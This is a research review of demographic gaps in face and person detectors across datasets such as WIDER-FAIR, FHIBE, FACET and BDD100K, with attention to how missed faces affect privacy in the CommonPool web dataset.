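WIDER-FAIR, published in June 2026, is the newest of the labelled collections. Moussi and colleagues took its faces from WIDER FACE and labelled each as Asian, Black, Indian or White. They trained YOLOv5, a general object detector, to find faces and measured its recall on a fixed set of test photographs. They chose these photographs so that difficulties unrelated to ethnicity were equally common in every group.

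They then repeated the training without the Asian, the Black or the Indian faces, keeping the number of training images the same. The table gives the recall for each group, averaged over three training runs and over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.65.

| Left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black faces | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
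| Indian faces | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Recall is lowest for Black people in every row, and it was also lowest for them when all four groups were in the training data. Leaving them out of training lowered it by another two or three points.

A shortage of training examples can't fully explain the differences in recall between groups. The detector found Asian and Indian people more often than White people, even when it had trained on no faces from their group. About 71% of the labelled faces are of White people, and each of the other three groups makes up roughly a tenth. If recall depended mainly on the number of examples, it would be highest for White people and about the same for the other three groups.

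Underexposure may explain part of the gap, because it removes more detail from darker skin. WIDER FACE labels lighting only as normal or extreme, so a slightly underexposed face counts as normal. Comparing only test photographs with the same lighting label would therefore not remove the effect.

The faces in WIDER-FAIR are easier to detect than those CommonPool's blurring tends to miss. Moussi and colleagues removed every photograph with even one face that was heavily blurred, almost entirely hidden or smaller than 0.15% of the image (16 pixels square in the football team's stored photograph). One tiny face in the background therefore excludes everyone in front as well. The researchers removed these photographs because they did not know whether one group's pictures were more difficult than another's. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves the gap among very small faces unmeasured.

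One person assigned all the group labels, from appearance alone. The whole photograph was dropped if it contained a face that this annotator could not place or that fitted none of the four groups. To check the labels, Moussi and colleagues used a simple program to predict each face's group from the most similar faces, and the predictions mostly matched the annotator's labels. This shows that the labels are consistent, but an annotator who made the same mistake every time would also pass the check.

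They chose ethnicity over skin tone because lighting changes how dark a face looks. For example, Barack Obama's skin tone differs between two pictures in their collection. They used a program trained on FairFace to guess each person's group, so that they could stop adding images of groups they already had enough of. Moussi and colleagues object that this program's errors may have affected which faces entered the collection. *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems by Demographic Bias Mitigation* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) had instead used skin tone, with a commercial service labelling more than 35,000 WIDER FACE faces by skin tone, sex and age.

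### Photographs of people who described themselves

Both sets of labels rest on a stranger's judgement. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which avoids this by having the people pictured report their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who agreed to take part and were paid.

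Xiang and colleagues tested two detectors on it, MTCNN and RetinaFace. They measured average recall, which is recall averaged over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.82 counts as a success at only seven of the ten cut-offs, so an average recall of 0.80 doesn't mean the detector missed a fifth of the faces. Some of the shortfall comes from boxes that sit slightly off the face, which matter much less for blurring than missed faces do.

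The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* gives the results by Fitzpatrick skin type and reports the same test on 8,519 labelled examples from WIDER FACE.

| Average recall | VI (darkest) | V | IV | III | II | I (lightest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN, FHIBE | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RetinaFace, FHIBE | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
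| MTCNN, WIDER FACE | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| RetinaFace, WIDER FACE | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

MTCNN did worst on the darkest skin in both collections, while RetinaFace did almost equally well on all six skin types. RetinaFace's results are a better indication than MTCNN's of how SCRFD would perform, because RetinaFace and SCRFD were both trained on WIDER FACE and three of SCRFD's four designers also worked on RetinaFace. RetinaFace's similar performance across skin types therefore makes a large skin-tone gap less likely for SCRFD on clear faces.

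FHIBE provides much weaker evidence about small faces, because the people in it generally stand closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the picture than people in web photographs. Xiang and colleagues also painted over bystanders who had not agreed to appear, which removed the kind of background face that SCRFD is most likely to miss. The WIDER FACE photographs are harder for detectors, but more than half of the 8,519 examples show the lightest skin type and only 466 show the darkest.

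The gaps also changed when Xiang and colleagues combined several characteristics. Among groups with at least ten people, RetinaFace did best on women with type I skin and Asian ancestry and worst on men with type II skin and African ancestry. MTCNN did best on women with type II skin and African ancestry and worst on men with type IV skin and European ancestry. A finding about one detector therefore may not hold for another.

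### Why a small test can show a gap by chance

Mittal and colleagues also reported differences in accuracy by skin tone on F2LA, their collection of labelled web photographs. They defined a detector's "disparity" as the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups. At an IoU cut-off of 0.6, the disparity across skin-tone groups was 8.4 points for MTCNN, 7.0 for RetinaFace and 5.9 for BlazeFace.

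These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because the test set has only 288 faces, or 48 per group if spread evenly over six skin tones. With so few faces, a detector that treated everyone alike would still score differently from group to group by chance. At MTCNN's overall accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points between groups, and at BlazeFace's, nearly 7. RetinaFace's figure stands out a little more, since chance would produce about 5. Mittal and colleagues also found that different detectors favoured different groups, which could result from chance or from real differences between the detectors.

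Moussi and colleagues reviewed the earlier work, including *Bias and Fairness in Face Detection* by Menezes, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), and conclude that darker-skinned people tend to be at a disadvantage in all of it. Because F2LA is so small, the evidence for this comes more from the other studies, including the kiosk test by Cook and colleagues, in which two older detectors missed people with the darkest skin far more often.

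### Photographs damaged on purpose

The largest study of differences between groups is the test of artificially damaged photographs by Dooley and colleagues, in which an error means that the face count from Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's service changed after the damage. They combined four datasets:

- Adience, with 14,919 cropped web portraits in which people had judged age and gender.
- UTKFace, with 22,105 portraits labelled by a program and checked by people.
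- MIAP, with 8,194 photographs of whole scenes from Google's Open Images.
- The Casual Conversations Dataset, with 21,444 frames from videos of actors who stated their own age and gender.

Only the last dataset has labels for skin type and lighting. On its damaged frames, the error rate was 9.7% for people with Fitzpatrick types IV to VI and 8.5% for those with types I to III. The rate for darker skin was therefore about 15% higher, although a figure caption in the same paper gives roughly 25%. The gap was wider among men aged 19 to 45, with 27 errors on darker-skinned men for every 20 on lighter-skinned men.

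Lighting made a bigger difference than any of these factors. The error rate was 12.5% in dim light, 60% higher than the 7.8% in bright light. The gap between skin types was narrower in dim light. The odds of an error were 3% higher for darker-skinned people in dim light and 9% higher in bright light.

None of the four datasets has boxes around its faces, so Dooley and colleagues used each service's own count on the undamaged photograph as the truth, and faces missed there don't count. This can hide a large gap, as in an invented example where a detector is much worse at finding the people in group B:

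| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faces in the photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed in the undamaged photographs | 20 | 200 |
| Found at first, lost after the damage | 98 | 80 |
| Error rate by this method | 10% | 10% |
| Missed in the damaged photographs in total | 118 | 280 |

The method shows no gap, although more than twice as many people in group B go undetected. The same effect could have hidden part of the skin-tone gap in dim light, if the services had already missed the hardest darker-skinned faces in the undamaged images. This probably matters little for centred portraits, on which modern detectors seldom fail, and more for MIAP's scenes.

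Dooley and colleagues checked their method against 772 photographs in which they drew boxes around the faces by hand. The errors in face counts had a correlation of 0.91 with the precision of the detected boxes. However, precision does not count missed faces, so this check did not cover them.

### Commercial and academic detectors

The companies don't publish how their services work, so the first study could not show whether the gaps were specific to commercial services. In *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on three openly available detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face, which they chose for their high scores on WIDER FACE's hard set. They left out the Casual Conversations Dataset because its licence might forbid altering the images, so they had no skin-type labels.

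Later that year, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) evaluated all six detectors and all four datasets together in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They replaced the face count with average precision, again treating the boxes from the undamaged photograph as correct. Damage affected the results for darker-skinned people more with every detector. Dim light made results worse with every detector except YOLO5Face.

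The first paper concludes that the commercial services are always at least as biased as one of the academic detectors, while the second finds no systematic difference between commercial and academic detectors. Neither result supports paying for a commercial detector to treat groups more equally. Replacing SCRFD with Rekognition might have found more faces in CommonPool, as the builders' own check suggests, but it would not necessarily have spread the misses more evenly across groups.

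### Men and women

Most studies found that detectors miss men more often than women. This fits the CommonPool audit, in which the missed faces were less often labelled female. By contrast, women often fare worse in face recognition, the matching of faces to identities.

In F2LA, all four detectors found a larger share of the women than of the men. The percentages below use an IoU cut-off of 0.5 and are consistent with totals of 117 women and 169 men.

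| | MTCNN | BlazeFace | DSFD | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 85.5% | 70.9% | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| Men | 72.8% | 62.1% | 93.5% | 85.8% |

RetinaFace missed 11 women and 24 men, so its gap could easily be due to chance. MTCNN's gap of almost 13 points is too large to be chance.

Mittal and colleagues drew loose boxes around some small faces of men, which accounts for part of the gap between men and women. If the hand-drawn box is 27 pixels square and the detector's box is 20 pixels square and lies inside it, the IoU is 0.55. The detection counts at a cut-off of 0.5 but fails at 0.6, although it covers the face. For three of the four detectors, the gap was wider at 0.6 than at 0.5. So some of the men counted as missed in F2LA would have been blurred.

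FHIBE, whose face boxes are drawn much more carefully, shows a smaller gap in the same direction. RetinaFace's average recall was 0.81 for people who use "she" and 0.79 for those who use "he", and MTCNN's was 0.69 and 0.66. Both detectors also performed better for women on WIDER FACE and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

FHIBE records so much about each picture that Xiang and colleagues could look for the cause, using statistical models to find which recorded features went with poor detection. For RetinaFace, one of the main ones was the absence of visible hair. In pictures of men this often meant baldness, but in pictures of women it usually meant a close-fitting head covering, which made detection easier because it left the outline of the face clear. This suggests training on more bald people, since adding men in general would add bald people only slowly.

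In the six-detector study by Dooley and colleagues, the detectors did worse on men in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and worse on women in four, with no difference in one. The researchers also suspected hair, suggesting that it may make women's heads take up more of the picture, but their datasets had no measurements to test this.

Not all studies find men at a disadvantage, and Moussi and colleagues report that Menezes and colleagues found the opposite. The first study of damaged photographs found no significant gap on UTKFace, and the second found its smallest gaps there. Moussi and colleagues measured a recall of 76% for women and 73% for men. Overall recall in this experiment was about 14 percentage points lower than in their experiment on ethnicity, and they don't explain why, so figures from the two experiments should not be compared directly.

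### Older people and children

Face detectors did worse on older people in nearly every test. In the six-detector study, results were worse for the oldest group than for the middle-aged group in every dataset that allowed the comparison. The gap was widest in MIAP's whole scenes, where Amazon's service made 145% more errors on the oldest people in the first study. The gap was small in FHIBE's ordinary photographs, where RetinaFace's average recall was 0.80 for people aged 18 to 29 and 0.77 for those over 60. On WIDER FACE, RetinaFace's average recall was 0.72 for young adults and 0.66 for seniors, of whom there were only 348.

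The audit of CommonPool seems to contradict this, because the faces SCRFD missed looked younger on average than those it found. Both results can be right if the small faces in web images belong mostly to younger people.

There is little evidence about face detection in children. FHIBE includes nobody under 18, and the low error rates for young children in damaged photographs come from centred portraits. These results are not evidence that a child's face is harder to detect than an adult's at the same size. But in a group photograph, a child's head is smaller than those of the adults standing beside them, so the child's face covers fewer pixels.

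### Does training on more balanced data help?

Further training raised MTCNN's accuracy on F2LA but did not close the gap between men and women. Mittal and colleagues also tried training on subsets with equal numbers of faces from each group, and measured the effect at an IoU cut-off of 0.6.

| MTCNN | Women found | Men found | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 70.9% | 56.2% | 14.7 |
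| After training on all faces | 94.9% | 77.5% | 17.4 |
| After training on a gender-balanced subset | 94.9% | 78.1% | 16.8 |

Women gained more than men from the extra training. MTCNN missed men at 1.5 times the rate it missed women before the training, and at 4.4 times the rate afterwards. Balancing the numbers made almost no difference.

The result was better for skin tone. The standard deviation between skin-tone groups fell from 8.4 points to 6.5 after training on all faces, and to 5.6 after training on a subset balanced by skin tone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional photographs. Balancing contributed about one point, which could be due to chance in a test of 288 faces.

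Leaving one sex out of training can narrow the gap in recall between the sexes by making the detector worse. When Moussi and colleagues trained YOLOv5 without women, the gap fell from 3.0 points to 1.4 because recall for women, which had been higher than for men, dropped from 76.0% to 74.5%. Recall for men hardly changed. This detector treats the sexes more equally but would leave more people unblurred. Training without men widened the gap to 7.7 points.

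Raising the recall of the worst-off group is therefore more useful for privacy than narrowing the gap between groups. In the ethnicity experiment, including Black people in the training data did both, since it raised their recall without much changing anyone else's.

### The one test of SCRFD

In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) of the Netherlands Forensic Institute ran SCRFD on pictures of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. Image generators created the people and placed each of them in everyday scenes. Other programs degraded the pictures to resemble security-camera footage, with some faces about 64 pixels wide and others about 32.

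SCRFD found no face in 14.9% of the images. Each image was generated to show a person, so nearly all of these should be misses. YuNet, a second free detector, found a face in more than three quarters of them, leaving 3.4% of all images with no face found by either detector. The 14.9% figure can't be applied to CommonPool, where images are mostly sharper but the input is smaller and the people are real.

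The study's main results concern false matches in face recognition, in which a program mistakes two people for the same person. In the degraded images, these were two to three times as common as average for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces, and almost absent for European ones. A false match is a different error from a missed face, so these results are not evidence that SCRFD misses more faces from the same groups. Geradts lists SCRFD's failures by ancestry group only in supplementary tables, and the article discusses them for all groups together.

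Geradts also found that a single setting can matter more than the choice of detector. A commercial system used in forensic work failed on 22% of the images with its default minimum face size, and on 3.3% after Geradts lowered it. Most of the faces it missed at the default were small ones from the simulated cameras. Running SCRFD on 224-pixel images was a similar choice of setting.

*FairDeFace* tested programs that disguise faces, several of which run a detector first and produce nothing if it finds no face. Some failed on a significant number of photographs, especially of Asian women and Black men. The photographs are portraits of one person each, from collections made for face recognition, so a weak detector can lead to unequal protection even on easy pictures.

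### Percentage points and relative error

The same result can be described as "60% more errors" or as a difference of five percentage points. The table lists both measures for the studies that give error rates. The gap is the first rate minus the second, and the last column shows how much higher the first rate is relative to the second.

| Test | Groups compared | Error rates | Gap in points | Relative difference |
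|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moussi and colleagues, YOLOv5 trained without Asian faces | Black, White | 14.3%, 10.5% | 3.8 | 36% higher |
| Dooley and colleagues, three services, damaged video frames | Darker skin, lighter skin | 9.7%, 8.5% | 1.2 | 14% higher |
| Cook and colleagues, Dlib, kiosk photographs | Darkest skin, lightest skin | 5.9%, 0.3% | 5.6 | 18 times as high |
| Moussi and colleagues, YOLOv5 | Men, women | 27.0%, 24.0% | 3.0 | 13% higher |
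| Mittal and colleagues, MTCNN | Men, women | 27.2%, 14.5% | 12.7 | 87% higher |
| Mittal and colleagues, DSFD | Men, women | 6.5%, 0.9% | 5.7 | 7.6 times as high |
| Dooley and colleagues, three services, damaged MIAP scenes | Men, women | 15.4%, 13.7% | 1.7 | 12% higher |

The studies in the table agree on the direction of the difference for darker skin. Women also have an advantage in every row, but Menezes and colleagues found the reverse, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the detector.

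Relative differences look largest when errors are rare. DSFD misses men at 7.6 times the rate it misses women, but that ratio is based on 11 missed men and one missed woman. A dataset builder can use the gap in percentage points to see how many additional people stay exposed. In the first row, out of 1,000 visible faces in each group, 38 more Black people than White people would remain unblurred.

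Neither number is likely to stay the same when faces get smaller. Suppose the odds of a miss are always 1.42 times as high for Black people as for White people, the ratio in the first row. If the detector misses 2% of White people when faces are large and clear, it misses 2.8% of Black people. At a smaller size where it misses 40% of White people, it misses 49% of Black people. When faces are so tiny that it misses 95% of White people, it misses 96% of Black people. The gap would be widest for faces of intermediate size, which the detector finds about half the time, and tests on clear portraits would show almost no gap. FairFace, FHIBE and WIDER-FAIR mostly leave out these intermediate faces, but they may account for many of the misses in CommonPool.

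## Measured differences between groups in person detection

Person detectors draw boxes around whole people. They can find people whose faces a face detector misses, because a body is much larger than a face. A standing child is about eleven times as tall as their face is wide, so in SCRFD's input the football player whose face is 9 pixels wide is about 100 pixels tall.

Several teams have tested person detectors on street scenes, and some separated the effects of occlusion and lighting from those of skin tone, which few studies of face detectors do. The results don't transfer directly to faces because clothes cover most of a pedestrian's body. A person detector could therefore work equally well on all skin tones even if a face detector did not.

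### Pedestrians labelled by skin type

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran the first large test of this kind in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They used BDD100K, a collection of pictures taken from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sorted pedestrians into Fitzpatrick skin types I to III and IV to VI. They first tried to label everyone, but even the same labeller gave different answers for the same person on different days, so they kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 square pixels. A standing adult who just meets this minimum is about 170 pixels tall, with a face about 14 pixels wide.

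Three paid workers judged the skin type of each of the 4,979 pedestrians who appeared large in the training pictures. At least two agreed on a skin type for 3,513 people, 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned. Wilson and colleagues labelled the smaller validation set themselves and found 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

They then ran eight versions of two general object detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The detectors were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and not on either set of driving pictures. The table gives the average precision (AP) over the eight versions, at a loose and a strict IoU cut-off.

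| Pedestrians tested | Lighter, IoU 0.5 | Darker, IoU 0.5 | Lighter, IoU 0.75 | Darker, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set, everyone | 92.0 | 91.4 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Validation set, without partly hidden people | 94.9 | 94.8 | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| Training set, everyone | 90.7 | 93.2 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Training set, without partly hidden people | 94.6 | 95.1 | 68.6 | 65.1 |

The paper's main result is the gap of 11.2 points in the first row at the strict cut-off. At the loose cut-off the gap is 0.6 points, so the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. This matters less for privacy than a failure to find people would, because an inaccurate box can still contain the face. For example, a box that cuts off the lowest 30% of a pedestrian's body has an IoU of 0.7 and fails the strict test.

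Some of the inaccuracy may come from the labels, because BDD100K's boxes often include an umbrella or suitcase the person is carrying, while COCO's usually don't. One version of Faster R-CNN had a gap of 9.5 points at the strict cut-off when trained on COCO and 6.3 points when trained on BDD100K.

The validation set is also small. Wilson and colleagues estimate that with 100 darker-skinned people, the measured AP for that group could be off by as much as 17 points. Confirming a gap of 5 points would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

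### Partly hidden pedestrians

Pedestrians behind cars or other people are harder to detect, so a detector could do worse on one group simply because its members appear more often in crowds. Removing partly hidden people from the validation set widened the gap at the strict cut-off from 11.2 to 12.5 points.

In the larger training set, a gap appeared only after Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people. Lighter-skinned people then scored 3.5 points higher. About 32% of the lighter-skinned people had been partly hidden, against 28% of the darker-skinned people, so this may have lowered the lighter group's score more. The 3.5-point gap is probably a better estimate than the 12.5-point gap because it is based on 2,425 people rather than fewer than 487. At the loose cut-off, darker-skinned people scored half a point higher.

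*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors' miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher on average when a joint in the lower body was hidden, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also did worse on people standing with their legs together. In a team photograph, children stand with their legs together and the front row hides the legs of those behind, so person detectors trained on pedestrians may miss some of the same children as SCRFD.

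### Time of day and the weight of each group in training

Wilson and colleagues tested whether time of day explained the gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people, using Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. At the strict cut-off the gap was 6.3 points over all hours and 5.5 points in daytime pictures, so night scenes explain little of it. At night the detector scored higher for darker-skinned people, but the night pictures included only 15 of them. Time of day is a rough measure of light, because a person can stand in deep shade at noon.

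Wilson and colleagues also tested whether having fewer training examples of darker-skinned people caused the gap. The training pictures show about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. A detector normally learns by reducing its total error over all examples, so the larger group can have up to 3.5 times as much influence on what the detector learns. They multiplied the penalty for errors on darker-skinned people by different weights and trained the detector ten times with each weight.

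| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter, IoU 0.75 | Darker, IoU 0.75 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal training) | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

A weight of 3 raised the score for darker-skinned people by almost 5 points, but it also raised the score for lighter-skinned people, so the gap shrank by only about 1 point, less than the usual variation between training runs. The two groups' unequal weight in training therefore explains at most a small part of the gap. More varied pictures of darker-skinned people might still help, because reweighting only makes the detector learn more from the pictures it already has.

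### A gap of 7.5 points that disappeared

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of driving pictures. In the revised version of the paper, the shares of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned pedestrians that the detectors missed differ by 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The first version reported a gap of 7.52 points, which became widely known in August 2023, with the detectors missing 38.58% of darker-skinned and 31.05% of lighter-skinned pedestrians.

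Two detectors accounted for nearly all of the original gap. The table shows their miss rates, with Faster R-CNN for comparison. The revised figures are for dry weather only.

| Detector | Lighter, first version | Darker, first version | Lighter, revised | Darker, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.08% | 38.78% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 10.76% | 38.78% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.72% | 4.31% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
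| Average of all eight | 31.05% | 38.58% | 25.49% | 25.89% |

In the first version, the average gap for the other six detectors was only 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet missed exactly the same share of darker-skinned people, and their rates were also close both by day and by night. This suggests the two runs shared a fault, which would explain why the gap disappeared in the revision.

The first version also reported that the skin-tone gap widened from 7.14 points by day to 9.68 at night. YOLOX and RetinaNet also account for this increase. The other six detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often at night, by 2 points on average.

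The original figure had already spread by then. King's College London reported it in a 2023 press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*, which named the shortage of darker-skinned people in training pictures as a major cause. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents treated the finding as a credible risk of harm in its 2023 entry, *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems*.

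Li and colleagues' results are also not independent of the 2019 study. They had 3,513 skin-tone labels, the same number that Wilson and colleagues obtained for the training pictures of BDD100K, one of the four collections. The miss rates are also consistent with a group of 789 darker-skinned people. The labels therefore appear to describe the same large pedestrians. In both studies, Faster R-CNN did slightly better on the darker-skinned pedestrians at an IoU of 0.5.

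### Skin tone and hair in FACET

Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, criticised earlier skin-tone labels for object detection as noisy, often because the labellers were untrained. For FACET, Meta's test set of 32,000 photographs and 50,000 people, they trained labellers from six countries. Three labellers judged each person's skin on the Monk scale, each choosing at least two neighbouring tones. The researchers picked the photographs from captions and by eye, without running a detector. Unlike FairFace, FACET therefore doesn't leave out people whom detectors miss. It leaves out crowds, however, because the researchers dropped pictures with more than five people in the categories they wanted.

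They measured the recall of Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO:

| Monk tone | Recall, IoU 0.5 | Recall, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 98.4% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| 10 (darkest) | 96.5% | 80.4% |

At the loose cut-off, recall is nearly the same for tones 1 to 8 and falls only for tones 9 and 10, the two darkest. The detector missed 35 of every 1,000 people with the darkest tone and 16 of every 1,000 with the lightest. Only about 1,000 people in FACET have tone 10, but the difference is still too large to be chance.

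Gustafson and colleagues compared people with lighter skin (tones 1 to 3) and darker skin (tones 8 to 10) who had the same type of hair. At the loose cut-off, the detector found darker-skinned people slightly more often in five of the six hair types, including coily hair (98.5% against 98.2%) and dreadlocks (98.1% against 97.9%). The exception was bald people, for whom recall was 96.7% with darker skin and 99.0% with lighter skin. Much of the overall gap must therefore come from bald people and from people whose hair type was not labelled, for example because a hat covered their hair. Baldness was also associated with poorer face detection in FHIBE.

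The detector scored 9 points lower on darker-skinned people with dreadlocks than on lighter-skinned people with dreadlocks at the strict cut-off. It found the darker-skinned people but drew less accurate boxes around them, as it did for the pedestrians in BDD100K.

### Darkened photographs and simulated streets

FACET has labels for lighting, but this comparison of skin tones did not use them. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) used them in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* to test a newer detector, DETR. It detected lighter-skinned people better in well-lit scenes, but did about equally well on all skin tones in dim scenes. Poor light therefore doesn't explain the gap, at least for people who appear as large in the image as those in FACET.

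They also darkened the photographs by multiplying every pixel value by a factor between 0 and 1. Recall fell for all skin tones but remained highest for the lightest. This method doesn't add the sensor noise found in real night photographs, so it probably understates how hard it is to detect people at night.

When Pathiraja and colleagues kept only photographs in which all labelled people had the same skin tone, the advantage reversed, and DETR did better on darker-skinned people on every measure except its average confidence in correct boxes. The gap in the full collection may depend on which people appear together in a picture. The filter may also have caused the reversal by removing harder photographs, since pictures with several people are harder for detectors and more likely to mix skin tones.

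To control the scene completely, researchers placed computer-generated pedestrians in Carla, a driving simulator. Each run used one type of figure, so they could change its skin tone, sex or body size while keeping the town the same. Skin tone and sex made little difference to detection, but the detector DETR did worse on child-sized figures. The result for skin tone is weak evidence because the simulator offered only one figure for each tone, and its clothes left only the face and hands visible.

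### Children, size and women at night

The gap between children and adults is much larger than any of the skin-tone gaps that held up. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues found that detectors missed 46.57% of children and 26.91% of adults, a difference of 19.66 points. The revision gives a difference of 20.14 points. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found the same for all 24 of the older detectors he tested.

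The obvious explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults is that children look smaller in the picture. Li and colleagues showed that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults who appear the same size. For example, a child 1.2 metres tall standing 20 metres from the camera looks about as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 29 metres. If detectors missed children and adults equally often in such pairs, size would explain the whole gap.

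The gap remained when the test was repeated with only 20% to 80% of the adults. This was almost certain to happen, because removing adults at random doesn't change the share of them that a detector misses.

The simulator tests the effect of size more directly. DETR's confidence scores were as high for small bodies as for large ones near the car, and a difference appeared only further away. This supports size as the cause, but a detector that finds nearly everyone at close range would show no gap there, whatever the cause. The gap can also shrink when everyone is hard to see. The largest difference between body sizes fell from 9.45 points of average recall in clear air to 4.95 in the thickest fog.

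Size also can't explain why detectors miss women more often than men at night. In the first version, they missed about 20% of both men and women by day, but 40.05% of women and 36.55% of men at night. The revision also reports a higher miss rate for women at night. Women are shorter on average, but the height difference is the same by day. Darker or looser clothing might be the cause, but the images aren't labeled for clothing.

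In FACET, a Mask R-CNN detector found 99.3% of people who looked male to the labellers and 99.0% of those who looked female. The difference in good conditions is small, and it is the reverse of most face detection results, in which men do worse.

### Newer models, and people too small to label

Open-vocabulary detectors look for any object a user names. Gustafson and colleagues tested one of them, Detic, and a vision-language model called OFA, which locates whatever a phrase describes. Both had large gaps between age groups, but the group detected more often varied by category. At an IoU of 0.5, Detic found 55.3% of younger backpackers and 35.3% of older ones, but 26.7% of younger trumpeters and 45.5% of older ones.

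These figures don't show how often the models miss people altogether. A model that marks an older hiker as a person but not as a backpacker fails this test, although its box could still guide the blurring. Newer models of this kind don't seem to have been tested for differences by skin tone or age.

In the most recent check of a conventional detector, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured YOLO11's recall on FACET and Phase, two sets of labelled photographs. They found no systematic difference by sex or ethnicity, and the small gaps ran in opposite directions in the two sets. They then ran the detector on LAION-400M, which, like CommonPool, was scraped from the web through Common Crawl. One person checked 200 of these images by eye and found that 7.5% had at least one person the detector had missed, despite a low confidence threshold of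 0.25.

YOLO11 drew about 277 million boxes around people in the whole collection. Girrbach and colleagues discarded 77 million of them, or 28%, because one side was shorter than 30 pixels. Below that size, automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human labels. A standing person 30 pixels wide has a face 7 or 8 pixels wide, about the size at which SCRFD starts to fail.

Wilson and colleagues' limit of 10,000 square pixels had the same effect. Both studies can compare groups only among people who appear large enough in the image to label, so neither can show whether the gaps grow or shrink for people who appear smaller. In CommonPool, researchers could partly avoid this problem by labelling people in the larger originals on the source websites, then testing the detector on the shrunken copies.

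## What a missed face means for the person shown

A missed face identifies someone only when combined with other information, such as a name near the picture or another photograph of the same person with a name attached. Some unblurred images in CommonPool already come with a name, and a searcher can sometimes find one for the others.

### From a sharp face to a name

Suppose the newspaper's alt text for the football photograph was "Riverside under-12s celebrate promotion". Someone who downloads CommonPool with the default settings gets this caption, the image's web address, and a picture with nine blurred faces and two sharp ones. The address leads to the newspaper's site, where a match report may list the squad. If it doesn't, the downloader can crop one of the sharp faces and run a face recognition program, which compares it with photographs of named people and returns the closest matches.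 Blurring makes this matching harder but leaves the caption and the address unchanged.

Among the 854 images with unblurred faces, Hong and colleagues found a location in the caption or picture of 155 (18%) and a name in 52 (6%), and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At these rates, the full pool would contain about 20 million unblurred images with a location and 6.7 million with a name (4.9 to 8.5 million, allowing only for sampling error). Some of the names may belong to the photographer instead of the person shown. At least 647 of the images, about three quarters, had neither a name nor a location.

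Some of the unblurred images were screenshots with a sharp profile picture and a full name. Nobody needs face recognition to identify these people.

The text can also be sensitive. In the dataset, 139 images pair a full name with a religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and 20 of them had no face box. One caption from the search names a high school student who attended a queer event. The student had given an interview for a news article and submitted the photograph for it.

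For the 119 images with boxes, the caption still gives the name and the sensitive fact after blurring. If the detector misses the face, the image also links that fact to the person's appearance. A stranger could then recognise them in the street, or a company could store the face under the right name in a search database. Clearview AI built a face search database from photographs on social media, and regulators fined it millions for breaking data protection law.

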